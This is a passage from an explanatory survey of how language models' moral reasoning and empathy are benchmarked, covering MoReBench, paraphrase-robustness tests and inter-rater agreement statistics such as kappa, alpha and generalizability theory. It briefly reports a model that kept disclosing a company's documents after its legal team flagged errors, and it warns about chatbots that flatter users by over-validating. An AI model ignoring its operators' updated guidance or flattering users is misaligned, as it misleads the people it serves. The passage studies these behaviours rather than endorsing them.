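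Regret is also an imperfect measure of theory of mind, because it depends on choosing a good reply as well as predicting the partner's move. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, and its regret was still 0.238 in rock-paper-scissors and 0.839 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The counting program, which had no such help, scored 0.083 and 0.086. Llama had nothing left to predict, so its failures must have come from choosing the reply. The counting program also did well without any notion of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by what it achieves. That definition suits someone who needs a tutor that adjusts to each pupil, but it is too broad to support a claim that a model understands people.

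They also offer a way to check whether a task requires adaptation at all. Take the best strategy for one partner, $\pi'^*$, use it with another partner, $\pi''$, and calculate the average regret:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\text{functional}}(\pi'^*,\pi'')\big]$$

In rock-paper-scissors with three possible partners, who each always play a different move, the second partner is the same as the first a third of the time. The strategy that beats the first partner then scores just as well against the second. Otherwise it scores an average of 1.5 points less per round, so the average drop across all pairings is 1 point per round. The equivalent for an empathy benchmark is the earlier check that a good reply scores lower when it goes to the wrong person.

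### Moral scenarios with the relevant facts picked out

Moral items can likewise fail to separate reasoning about supplied facts from noticing those facts. Kilov and colleagues call the second ability moral sensitivity. They gave six models 12 published scenarios, including the well-known case of Heinz, who can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife. Models and people listed up to five relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and named further information that might matter. A panel of 590 people then compared pairs of replies on each ability.

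The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into a score $\beta$ for each contestant, where

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Human replies scored 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so raters would prefer its reply over the human one about 58% of the time.

In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new scenarios full of irrelevant detail. In one, a volunteer named Ethan visits the home of a family that wants to adopt a rescue cat. The story includes recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. The family's three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat. The children's welfare is probably the more serious matter, but the text gives it no more emphasis than the train.

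The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the chance that raters would prefer the model's reply to the human one. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
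| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than people on any ability in the first experiment, but three did worse than people at identifying relevant features in the second. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

Irrelevant detail may not be the whole cause, because the new scenarios also covered other subjects, could not have been in the training data, and were rated by a different group of people. A cleaner experiment would present the same scenario with and without the irrelevant detail. The human standard was also high, because the researchers chose the best human reply for each scenario. They did the same for a group of professional philosophers, but raters scored the philosophers' replies no higher than other people's. Either philosophical training adds little on everyday cases, or ordinary raters don't recognise what it adds.

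Even the new scenarios did not test whether a model would notice a moral question on its own, because the instructions told every model to expect questions about the moral aspects of a story. An assistant asked to file Ethan's report on the cat would not be told to expect a moral question.

### Performance and competence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human moral judgements. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, explains performance as producing appropriate outputs and competence as producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues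 identify three obstacles to testing for competence.

The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, for decades, so a model's thoughtful answer may come from their commentary. The proposed remedy is to write new, adversarial cases for which a familiar answer is unavailable or misleading. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

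Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations, moral and non-moral, can affect what is right, and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is generally fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the answer.

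Moral pluralism is the variation in moral standards between cultures and areas of life. One answer key isn't enough to test a system that people use worldwide. UAB Reporter describes a proposal for an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. People within one culture may also disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human verdicts when consensus was high but didn't reproduce the spread of opinion when consensus was low.

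New cases can only partly address the facsimile problem. Even if a model responded to relevant changes and ignored irrelevant ones across thousands of unfamiliar situations, a sceptic could still call it a very good imitation. That objection would matter on Borsboom's account, in which validity depends on what causes the answers, and researchers would have to look inside the model to settle it. A hospital deciding whether to take the model's advice could reasonably give the objection less weight, provided that its own cases resembled those in the test.

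### Scoring the reasoning

If a dilemma has several defensible answers, a benchmark can grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario and weighted each one from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (a critically important point). A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria.

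A perfect response makes every good point, avoids every fault and scores 100. One that does the reverse scores 0. On that scale, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

$$s = 100\times\frac{\sum_j |p_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is a criterion's weight and $c_j$ is 1 if the response makes the good point or avoids the fault, and 0 otherwise. Imagine a dilemma about whether a chess club should use an AI tutor. A short list might give +3 for raising the risk that pupils stop thinking for themselves, +2 for weighing this against faster progress, +1 for suggesting a trial period and −2 for advising the club to deceive parents. A response that meets all of these except the weighing scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 2)/8 = 75.

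Chiu and colleagues checked whether the scoring lists favoured one side. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions to 30 dilemmas, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is encouraging evidence that a fixed item can be scored without favouring either conclusion, though 30 dilemmas may be too few to detect a moderate bias.

Models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logical reasoning, such as explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. The grading covered the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers, though for closed models this was usually a generated summary. In several model families the largest model did worse than a smaller one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their steps and so have more chances to meet a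 criterion. Correcting the scores for length partly reversed the pattern.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the low scores are mostly due to the benchmark. Lazar also co-wrote the study that used Ethan's story. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. The table shows what share of the philosophers' criteria each kind of response covered in 100 cases.

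| Model | Open-ended answer | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |

The models could therefore list many considerations that they had left out of their answers. Leaving some out can be reasonable, since good advice concentrates on what matters most. But deciding what matters most is part of moral judgement, and asking for a list doesn't test it. Llama 3.1 8B was 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on answers but only 3 behind on lists, so the list task barely distinguishes a small model from a much stronger one.

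Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the human-written criteria. Under the instructions, each criterion should cover one point and reflect what most good responses would include, but some bundled two requirements, such as "suitable and humane", or demanded a particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for the criteria that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The rewording changed 44% of 11,450 criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

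A criterion that requires one particular argument penalises other reasonable ones, but a more general criterion is also easier to meet. After the rewrite of the criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. A criterion about "the people affected" would credit a response about Ethan that never mentioned the children. Chiu and colleagues had experts write both good and deliberately poor reasoning. Scoring both with the new criteria would show whether the rewrite removed unfair demands or just lowered the standard.

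The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and explicit analysis, and accept that a model could fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. Their evidence makes it hard to argue that models lack the relevant moral concepts, but it doesn't show that models reliably apply those concepts without a prompt to list them.

### What fixed, varied and interactive items can measure

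A fixed dataset works well for testing what a model can do once someone has described the situation. It can show whether the model recognises a false belief, names the considerations in a dilemma or avoids harmful advice, and it lets developers compare versions of a model on the same questions. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough when people want an insight and will make the decision themselves. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) distinguishes what a model values from whether it can work out what those values require in practice, and fixed questions have mostly covered the values.

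Sets of related fixed items can measure more than single items can, because a model's answers can be compared across versions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the moral features a model identifies stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. This test doesn't require deciding whether each answer is correct. However, a model that named "harm and fairness" in every story would also be perfectly stable, so a benchmark also needs some changes that should affect which features the model identifies.

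Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combined both kinds of change. They put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, an environmental monitor detects a chemical leak, but its instructions say to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of harm and ran each combination 100 times. They also added versions in which everyone involved, including whoever had authority, favoured the same option. They then measured four properties:

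- Stability: paraphrasing doesn't change how often the model chooses an action.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model's choices move in one direction or stay put.
- Decisiveness: the model doesn't choose almost at random.
- Pareto viability: the model takes the option that everyone involved prefers and has permission for.

Paraphrasing alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices by as much as 99 percentage points, and the choices of eight of the nine models moved by more than 50 points on at least one task. Running the same wording repeatedly wouldn't reveal this. If a model chooses an action in half of 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, even if the model would behave very differently with another wording.

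Varied items therefore expose instability that was already there but that a single item hides. The crossed design lets researchers separate the effects of wording and stakes. It still relies on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether a paraphrase preserves everything relevant. If a new wording makes the leak sound more urgent, a changed answer may be reasonable.

Consistency is also only part of good judgement. In a task about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details a customer asked for, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85–90% of the time. Both scored about 0.8 out of 1 overall. Claude went on disclosing even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online, so it stayed consistent but missed a relevant change. Libert and colleagues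 warn that training models to raise these scores could push the models towards rigid rules.

None of these items lets the other person respond, so measuring adaptation still requires interaction. Interaction can introduce uncontrolled variation, because two conversations may diverge after the first reply. The rock-paper-scissors experiment controlled this by fixing the partner's rule instead of its moves. A designer could do the same for Sam, giving him a set of facts and a rule for when he reveals each one. If the model asked about the funeral, Sam would reveal that his brother wants an apology. Otherwise, the model would have to advise him without that information. The resulting difference in advice would be part of what the test is meant to measure.

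If an actor or another language model plays Sam, the performance will vary, so each model needs to be tested several times with several versions of him. A simulated Sam also can't show how a conversation affects a real person. Measuring that requires tests with users over many turns. Advice to Sam has no fixed scoring rule like the one in rock-paper-scissors, so someone has to judge whether it suited him, and another judge may disagree.

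## How agreement between raters is measured

Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot replies to people in situations like Sam's and mark each one "empathic" or "not empathic". Inter-rater agreement is how closely their marks match. If the raters often disagree, a chatbot's score depends on who rated it.

### Why 85% agreement can be poor

| | Rater B: empathic | Rater B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
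| Rater A: empathic | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 replies. But each of them marks nearly nine replies in ten "empathic", so they would often agree even if they handed out their marks at random. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same totals but distributed the marks at random. Both raters would then say "empathic" for 0.88 × 0.87 of the replies and "not" for 0.12 × 0.13, so $P_e$ is about 0.78. This gives

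$$\kappa = \frac{0.850-0.781}{1-0.781} \approx 0.31$$

The two raters matched on 85 of the 100 replies, but chance alone would produce about 78 matches. They therefore achieved only about 7 of the roughly 22 further matches possible. They rarely agreed on which replies lacked empathy, since at least one rater marked 20 replies "not empathic" but both did so for only 5.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an almost identical table with a kappa of 0.32. In another of its tables, the raters also agree 85% of the time but use the two marks about equally often, and kappa is 0.70. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox, and several have proposed replacements for kappa. One is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which treats both marks as equally likely. Another, Gwet's AC1, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement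 than kappa does when one mark is much more common. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which compares the squared numbers of matches with the most that the raters' totals allow.

These replacements also have a weakness. Someone who marked every reply "empathic" without reading any would agree with rater B 87 times, more often than rater A does.

| Statistic | Raters A and B | Rater B and the person who doesn't read |
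|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| B-statistic | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Only kappa ranks the careful rater above the careless one. If a benchmark is supposed to detect replies that lack empathy, a low kappa is a useful warning. But it doesn't prove that the raters are bad at their job, because a set with so few poor replies gives them little chance to show they can recognise one.

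Reporting agreement separately for each mark shows the problem. Agreement on "empathic" is twice the number of replies both raters marked "empathic", divided by the total number of "empathic" marks, which gives 160/175, or 0.91. The same calculation for "not empathic" gives 10/25, or 0.40. Designers can also add more poor replies to the test.

### Scales, missing ratings and strict raters

Cohen's kappa suits categories without an order. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa takes account of the distance:

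$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty is $(i-j)^2$, so it is 1 for a one-point difference and 16 for a four-point difference.

Suppose Ana scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ben gives the same replies 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, while Cara gives them 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1. Ben and Cara each match Ana on three of the five replies, so each has an ordinary kappa of 0.50 with her. With quadratic weights, Ben's kappa rises to 0.90 and Cara's falls to −0.60, because Cara gave the top score to the reply Ana scored lowest and the bottom score to the one Ana scored highest.

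Both versions of kappa need two raters who score every item. Large rating projects often have many raters who each see only some of the items, and Krippendorff's alpha is designed for this. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with categories, ordered scales or measurements. A common alternative, Fleiss' kappa, also allows more than two raters but must drop any item that someone failed to rate. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) compared the two in simulations with half the ratings deleted at random, in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. Alpha was within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa was about 24% to 26% too low.

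*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort every item into unordered categories. The two are close but not identical, because alpha pools both raters' marks before estimating chance agreement. As a result, kappa tends to be higher than alpha when one rater is stricter than the other. If two raters each say yes to 60 items out of 100 and agree on 60, kappa and alpha are both 0.17. If one of them says yes to only 30 and they still agree on 60, kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20.

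For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items. It has a version for agreement and a version for consistency:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

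The rater variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, measures how much raters differ in severity. If one rater gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their consistency is a perfect 1, but their agreement is only 0.77. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a consistency value above the agreement value indicates a systematic difference between raters.

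*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests four questions for choosing a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient: whether the same raters score everything, whether they are a sample of possible raters or the only ones of interest, whether the study will use one rater's score or an average, and whether the scores themselves need to match or just their order. For a benchmark, whether matching order is enough depends on whether the same raters score every model. If they do, a strict rater lowers all the models' scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. If each model has its own raters, a model can rank lower because its raters were stricter, so the scores themselves need to match.

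| Statistic | Raters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two, who rate everything | Unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | Two, who rate everything | Ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Any kind |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical |

Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels can mislead because the same diagnoses can get a different label depending on the formula. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). Kappa also changes with how common each category is, and Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing it between studies except in broad terms.

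An agreement statistic also depends on which items were rated, and a single value doesn't show how much. Zapf and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of items from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the statistic each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

### Experts, crowdworkers and models rating empathy

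Aakriti Kumar and colleagues applied these methods to 200 text conversations in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another tried to help. Fifty conversations came from each of four datasets, and each dataset had its own framework, or set of questions for raters:

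- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, about empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has three, about expressing warmth, exploring the other person's experience and communicating an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine, most of them about how the reply would make its recipient feel, such as understood or accepted.
- Lend an Ear has six, which cover good habits, such as encouraging the person to say more, and bad ones, such as giving unsolicited advice.

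Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, each gave 1,050 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same, and crowdworkers supplied another 2,844. The researchers calculated a quadratically weighted kappa for each of the 21 questions. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the 21 values it lists is 0.33.)

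It would be easy to conclude from 0.60 and 0.58 that Gemini rates empathy as well as an expert. But the two figures don't compare the same things. The 0.58 compares one expert with another, whereas the 0.60 compares Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the three at about

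$$\frac{0.58\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1+2(0.58)}}\approx 0.68$$

By this rough estimate, Gemini came close to matching an expert, with help from instructions that explained the researchers' view of good empathic communication and included three conversations with expert scores. The other models did no better. In a supplementary table, the medians are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Most of Gemini's values in that table are lower than in the main results, but a few are higher.

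The crowd's low agreement with the experts is harder to discount because the researchers usually averaged several crowdworkers' ratings before comparing them. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

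### Counting questions and inferring understanding

The questions differ widely, which the medians don't show. The table covers six questions, and its first column of figures gives the middle value for the three pairs of experts.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
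| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding ("Interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed well about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as giving advice or asking a question. They agreed less when they had to infer what the supporter intended or whether the supporter had understood the other person. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower agreement partly to vague rating questions, and suggest using experts' agreement to find the ones that need rewriting.

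Agreement on "Interpretations" was 0.29, apparently because expert 1 read the question differently from the other two. Experts 2 and 3 agreed with each other at 0.62, but each agreed with expert 1 at less than 0.30. The median of the three ratings is usually close to the ratings of the two who agree, which may be how Gemini reached 0.59 even though the experts seemed divided.

Agreement can also be low because the conversations are too similar. The experts' agreement on fluency was only 0.28, though fluency should be easier to judge than understanding. If nearly all the conversations were fluent, the raters had few real differences to detect, as with the 100 replies that were mostly empathic.

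Gemini did worst on dismissed emotions, and the other two models had the same difficulty. This is a serious gap for a benchmark of emotional support, because dismissive replies are among the most important to catch. A designer who saw only the overall median would miss this gap.

Many studies instead turn the experts' median into a gold label, a single rating that counts as the correct answer, and score everyone else against it. A common measure is F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a rater finds with the share of the rater's finds that are correct. F1 requires an exact match, so if the gold label on a seven-point scale is 7, a rating of 6 scores no better than a 1. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the scale into "low" and "high", but they must then choose where to split it. For the same ratings on one question about feeling accepted, the F1 score between an expert and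 the crowd ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending on the split.

Asking more questions does not always give more information. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answers could be predicted almost completely from their answers to the others. Experts who thought a reply would make someone feel understood also thought it would make them feel validated, accepted and seen. The nine questions may therefore all measure the same general impression.

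### From agreement to generalizability

Kappa and alpha measure agreement between raters, but benchmark scores can also vary for other reasons. A model might respond well to messages about grief and badly to messages about quarrels at work, or answer the same message differently on a second run. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

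It starts by dividing the variance of the scores into parts. For an empathy benchmark they would be:

- Models: lasting differences in quality between the models, averaged over contexts and raters.
- Model by context: some models do relatively better in certain contexts.
- Model by rater: some raters prefer certain models.
- Run-to-run noise: the same model gives a better reply on one run than on another.

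Contexts also differ in difficulty, and raters in severity. These differences don't affect the ranking if every model faces the same contexts and raters, so the coefficient for ranking models leaves them out:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mc}}{n_c}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_c\,n_r\,n_e}}$$

The subscripts stand for models, contexts, raters and noise, and $n_c$, $n_r$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of contexts, raters and runs. Averaging over more contexts reduces only the error from contexts and the noise. A second coefficient also counts differences in the difficulty of contexts and the severity of raters as error, and is the right one when a model has to reach a fixed pass mark.

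Suppose the variances are 0.40 for models, 0.20 for model by context, 0.20 for model by rater and 0.20 for noise. With one context, one rater and one run, $G$ is 0.40/1.00, or 0.40. A designer who can afford 20 ratings per model could spend them in several ways:

| Contexts | Raters | Runs for each context and rater | Error variance | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 | 0.49 |
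| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.01 | 0.80 |

Repeating the same test 20 times barely raises $G$. Even an unlimited number of runs would bring it only to 0.50, because every run would repeat the same context and the same rater's preferences. Using five contexts and four raters reduces both of the larger errors. The calculation for this design assumes that each rater scores a fresh reply. If all four scored the same five replies, the noise would average out over five replies instead of 20, and $G$ would be 0.75.

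The example also shows that raters can agree closely on scores that generalize poorly. Suppose two raters score the same replies from the models to one message about a bereavement. The raters share the context and the random variation in that run, so only their different preferences among models, which make up 0.20 of the total variance of 1.00, lower the correlation between their scores. That correlation would be 0.80, but one rater's score would have a $G$ of only 0.40 as a measure of how the models would do with other messages and raters.

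*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found the same kind of gap in real data. Thirty American college students studying Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and replied to two emails. Two human raters and seven language models scored the 120 texts. The table shows the reliability of one rater's score, first for the particular task and then for other tasks of the same type.

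| | Human, stories | Human, emails | Model, stories | Model, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.651 |
| Other tasks of that type | 0.566 | 0.535 | 0.392 | 0.289 |

The human raters agreed more about emails than about stories, but their email scores were slightly worse at predicting how a student would do on another task of the same type. A student might answer one email well and the next badly. Supportive conversations, like emails, involve responding to a particular person, so the quality of one reply could also be a poor guide to the quality of the next. The exact figures are uncertain because there were 30 students and two tasks of each type.

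Song and colleagues also used the variances to estimate how many tasks and raters the test would need for the combined score to reach a reliability of 0.80. Each student would need four tasks of each type with one human rater, or two of each type with two raters.

A coefficient can be low because the models differ little, even when the raters and contexts are not at fault. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same theory to compare language models and reports a coefficient of only 0.60 for one quality, safety calibration. The paper attributes this to scores near the top of the scale for almost every model. In the example with five contexts and four raters, reducing the models' variance from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers $G$ from 0.80 to 0.50, although the raters are just as good. In that case the benchmark needs harder conversations,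 or its users should accept that the models are about equally good.

### Judging whether a request is appropriate

Pragmatic appropriateness is whether someone's wording suits the situation and the listener, and it has much in common with empathy. "Give me until Friday" may be fine between friends but rude to a professor. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, uses pragmatic appropriateness to show how a generalizability study works. All the data are simulated, so the numbers don't describe any real model, but Kishore knows what caused every score.

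In the simulation, 120 learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three language models act as raters. Each model rates every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Here the theory is used to distinguish between the learners' requests.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
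| Models rank the requests differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Some models are stricter | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Rankings depend on the combination of model and wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Some wordings produce stricter ratings | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Wordings change the ranking | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| A wording's strictness depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |

Researchers often check a model's ratings by running it again with the same instructions. In the simulation, this check gives a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, which looks excellent. But a model that misreads a request because of its training, or because of how the instructions are worded, will probably misread it again on the next run. The check counts those repeated errors as if they were real differences between requests:

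$$\frac{1.089+0.154+0.072+0.052}{1.089+0.154+0.072+0.052+0.108}\approx 0.93$$

Only the 1.089 would carry over to other models and wordings, so $G$ is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. It rises to 0.78 with five runs, 0.88 with four ratings spread over two models and two wordings, and 0.93 with 12 ratings from three models and four wordings.

These estimates are imprecise because three models provide little information about how models in general differ. The 95% confidence interval for differences in strictness between models runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Researchers can avoid the problem by claiming only that the scores reflect the judgement of these three models. With the 12-rating design, $G$ then rises to 0.98, because the test now measures the models' shared view. Likewise, a benchmark could measure with high reliability what a particular panel of three experts thinks, but that wouldn't show that three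 other experts would agree.

### Agreement without validity

Kishore also made the simulated models rate longer requests higher than the human raters do. The usual checks don't reveal this bias. The models' average rating correlates at 0.88 with the human average, and its weighted kappa with individual human raters is 0.72, compared with 0.63 between the humans themselves. The average ratings from models and humans are also almost identical. The bias shows up only when Kishore compares the gap between model and human ratings with request length. The models give an extra 0.23 points to a request one standard deviation (about ten words) longer than average.

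Human raters can share a bias too. Suppose raters of emotional support respond partly to whether a reply meets the person's need and partly to how warm it sounds. If these two qualities are unrelated, the variance of one rater's scores might divide like this:

$$\underbrace{0.30}_{\text{need}}+\underbrace{0.50}_{\text{warmth}}+\underbrace{0.20}_{\text{noise}}=1.00$$

Two such raters would correlate 0.80, because their scores differ only in noise. But each rater's scores would correlate only √0.30, or 0.55, with how well the replies met people's needs. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise but not the effect of warmth, so this second correlation can never exceed √(0.30/0.80), or 0.61. The average score from 100 raters would be very stable but would still depend mostly on warmth.

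Training can give raters a shared bias as well as remove one. If designers taught raters to count phrases such as "that sounds hard", kappa could be close to 1, but the benchmark would have the same fault as the automatic phrase count that ranked the wrong chatbot first. Raters who follow detailed rules agree because they ignore the same things, and some of those things may be part of the construct.

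Kumar's study shows how this could happen with sensible rules. Its instructions to the models recommend acknowledging feelings before solving problems and asking permission before giving advice. For the message about the brother's birthday, this approach suits the sender who wants someone to listen, but the one who needs advice might be helped more by an immediate suggestion. Raters who followed the rules could agree in marking that suggestion down as unsolicited advice.

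The experts may also share a narrow view, because one of them had trained with another. Their agreement is evidence that trained people can apply the frameworks consistently. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks describe what people in distress want, because the recipients' own ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, by largely the same team, offers some support for the rules, because ordinary participants reliably recognised replies that followed them as expressing more empathy. But a reply that expresses empathy may still not give the recipient the help they needed.

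Raters can also agree on every question and miss a fault that no question covers. In Northwestern University's account, Matthew Groh, a co-author of the study, warns about chatbots that validate too much, for example by assuring someone that they did everything right. None of the 21 questions tests for this, and several are about whether the reply validates, affirms or accepts the person, so raters could agree completely and still give a flattering reply high marks.

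Selecting questions by how well raters agree on them would widen the gap. A designer who kept only the questions on which the experts' kappa exceeded 0.60 would keep those about giving advice and asking questions, and drop the two about whether the supporter had understood the other person. The average kappa would go up, but the benchmark would no longer measure much of what people mean by empathy. Rewriting the vague questions is better, provided the new wording still covers understanding. Even then, some disagreement may remain because reasonable people want different things from a supportive reply.

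## When raters disagree for good reasons

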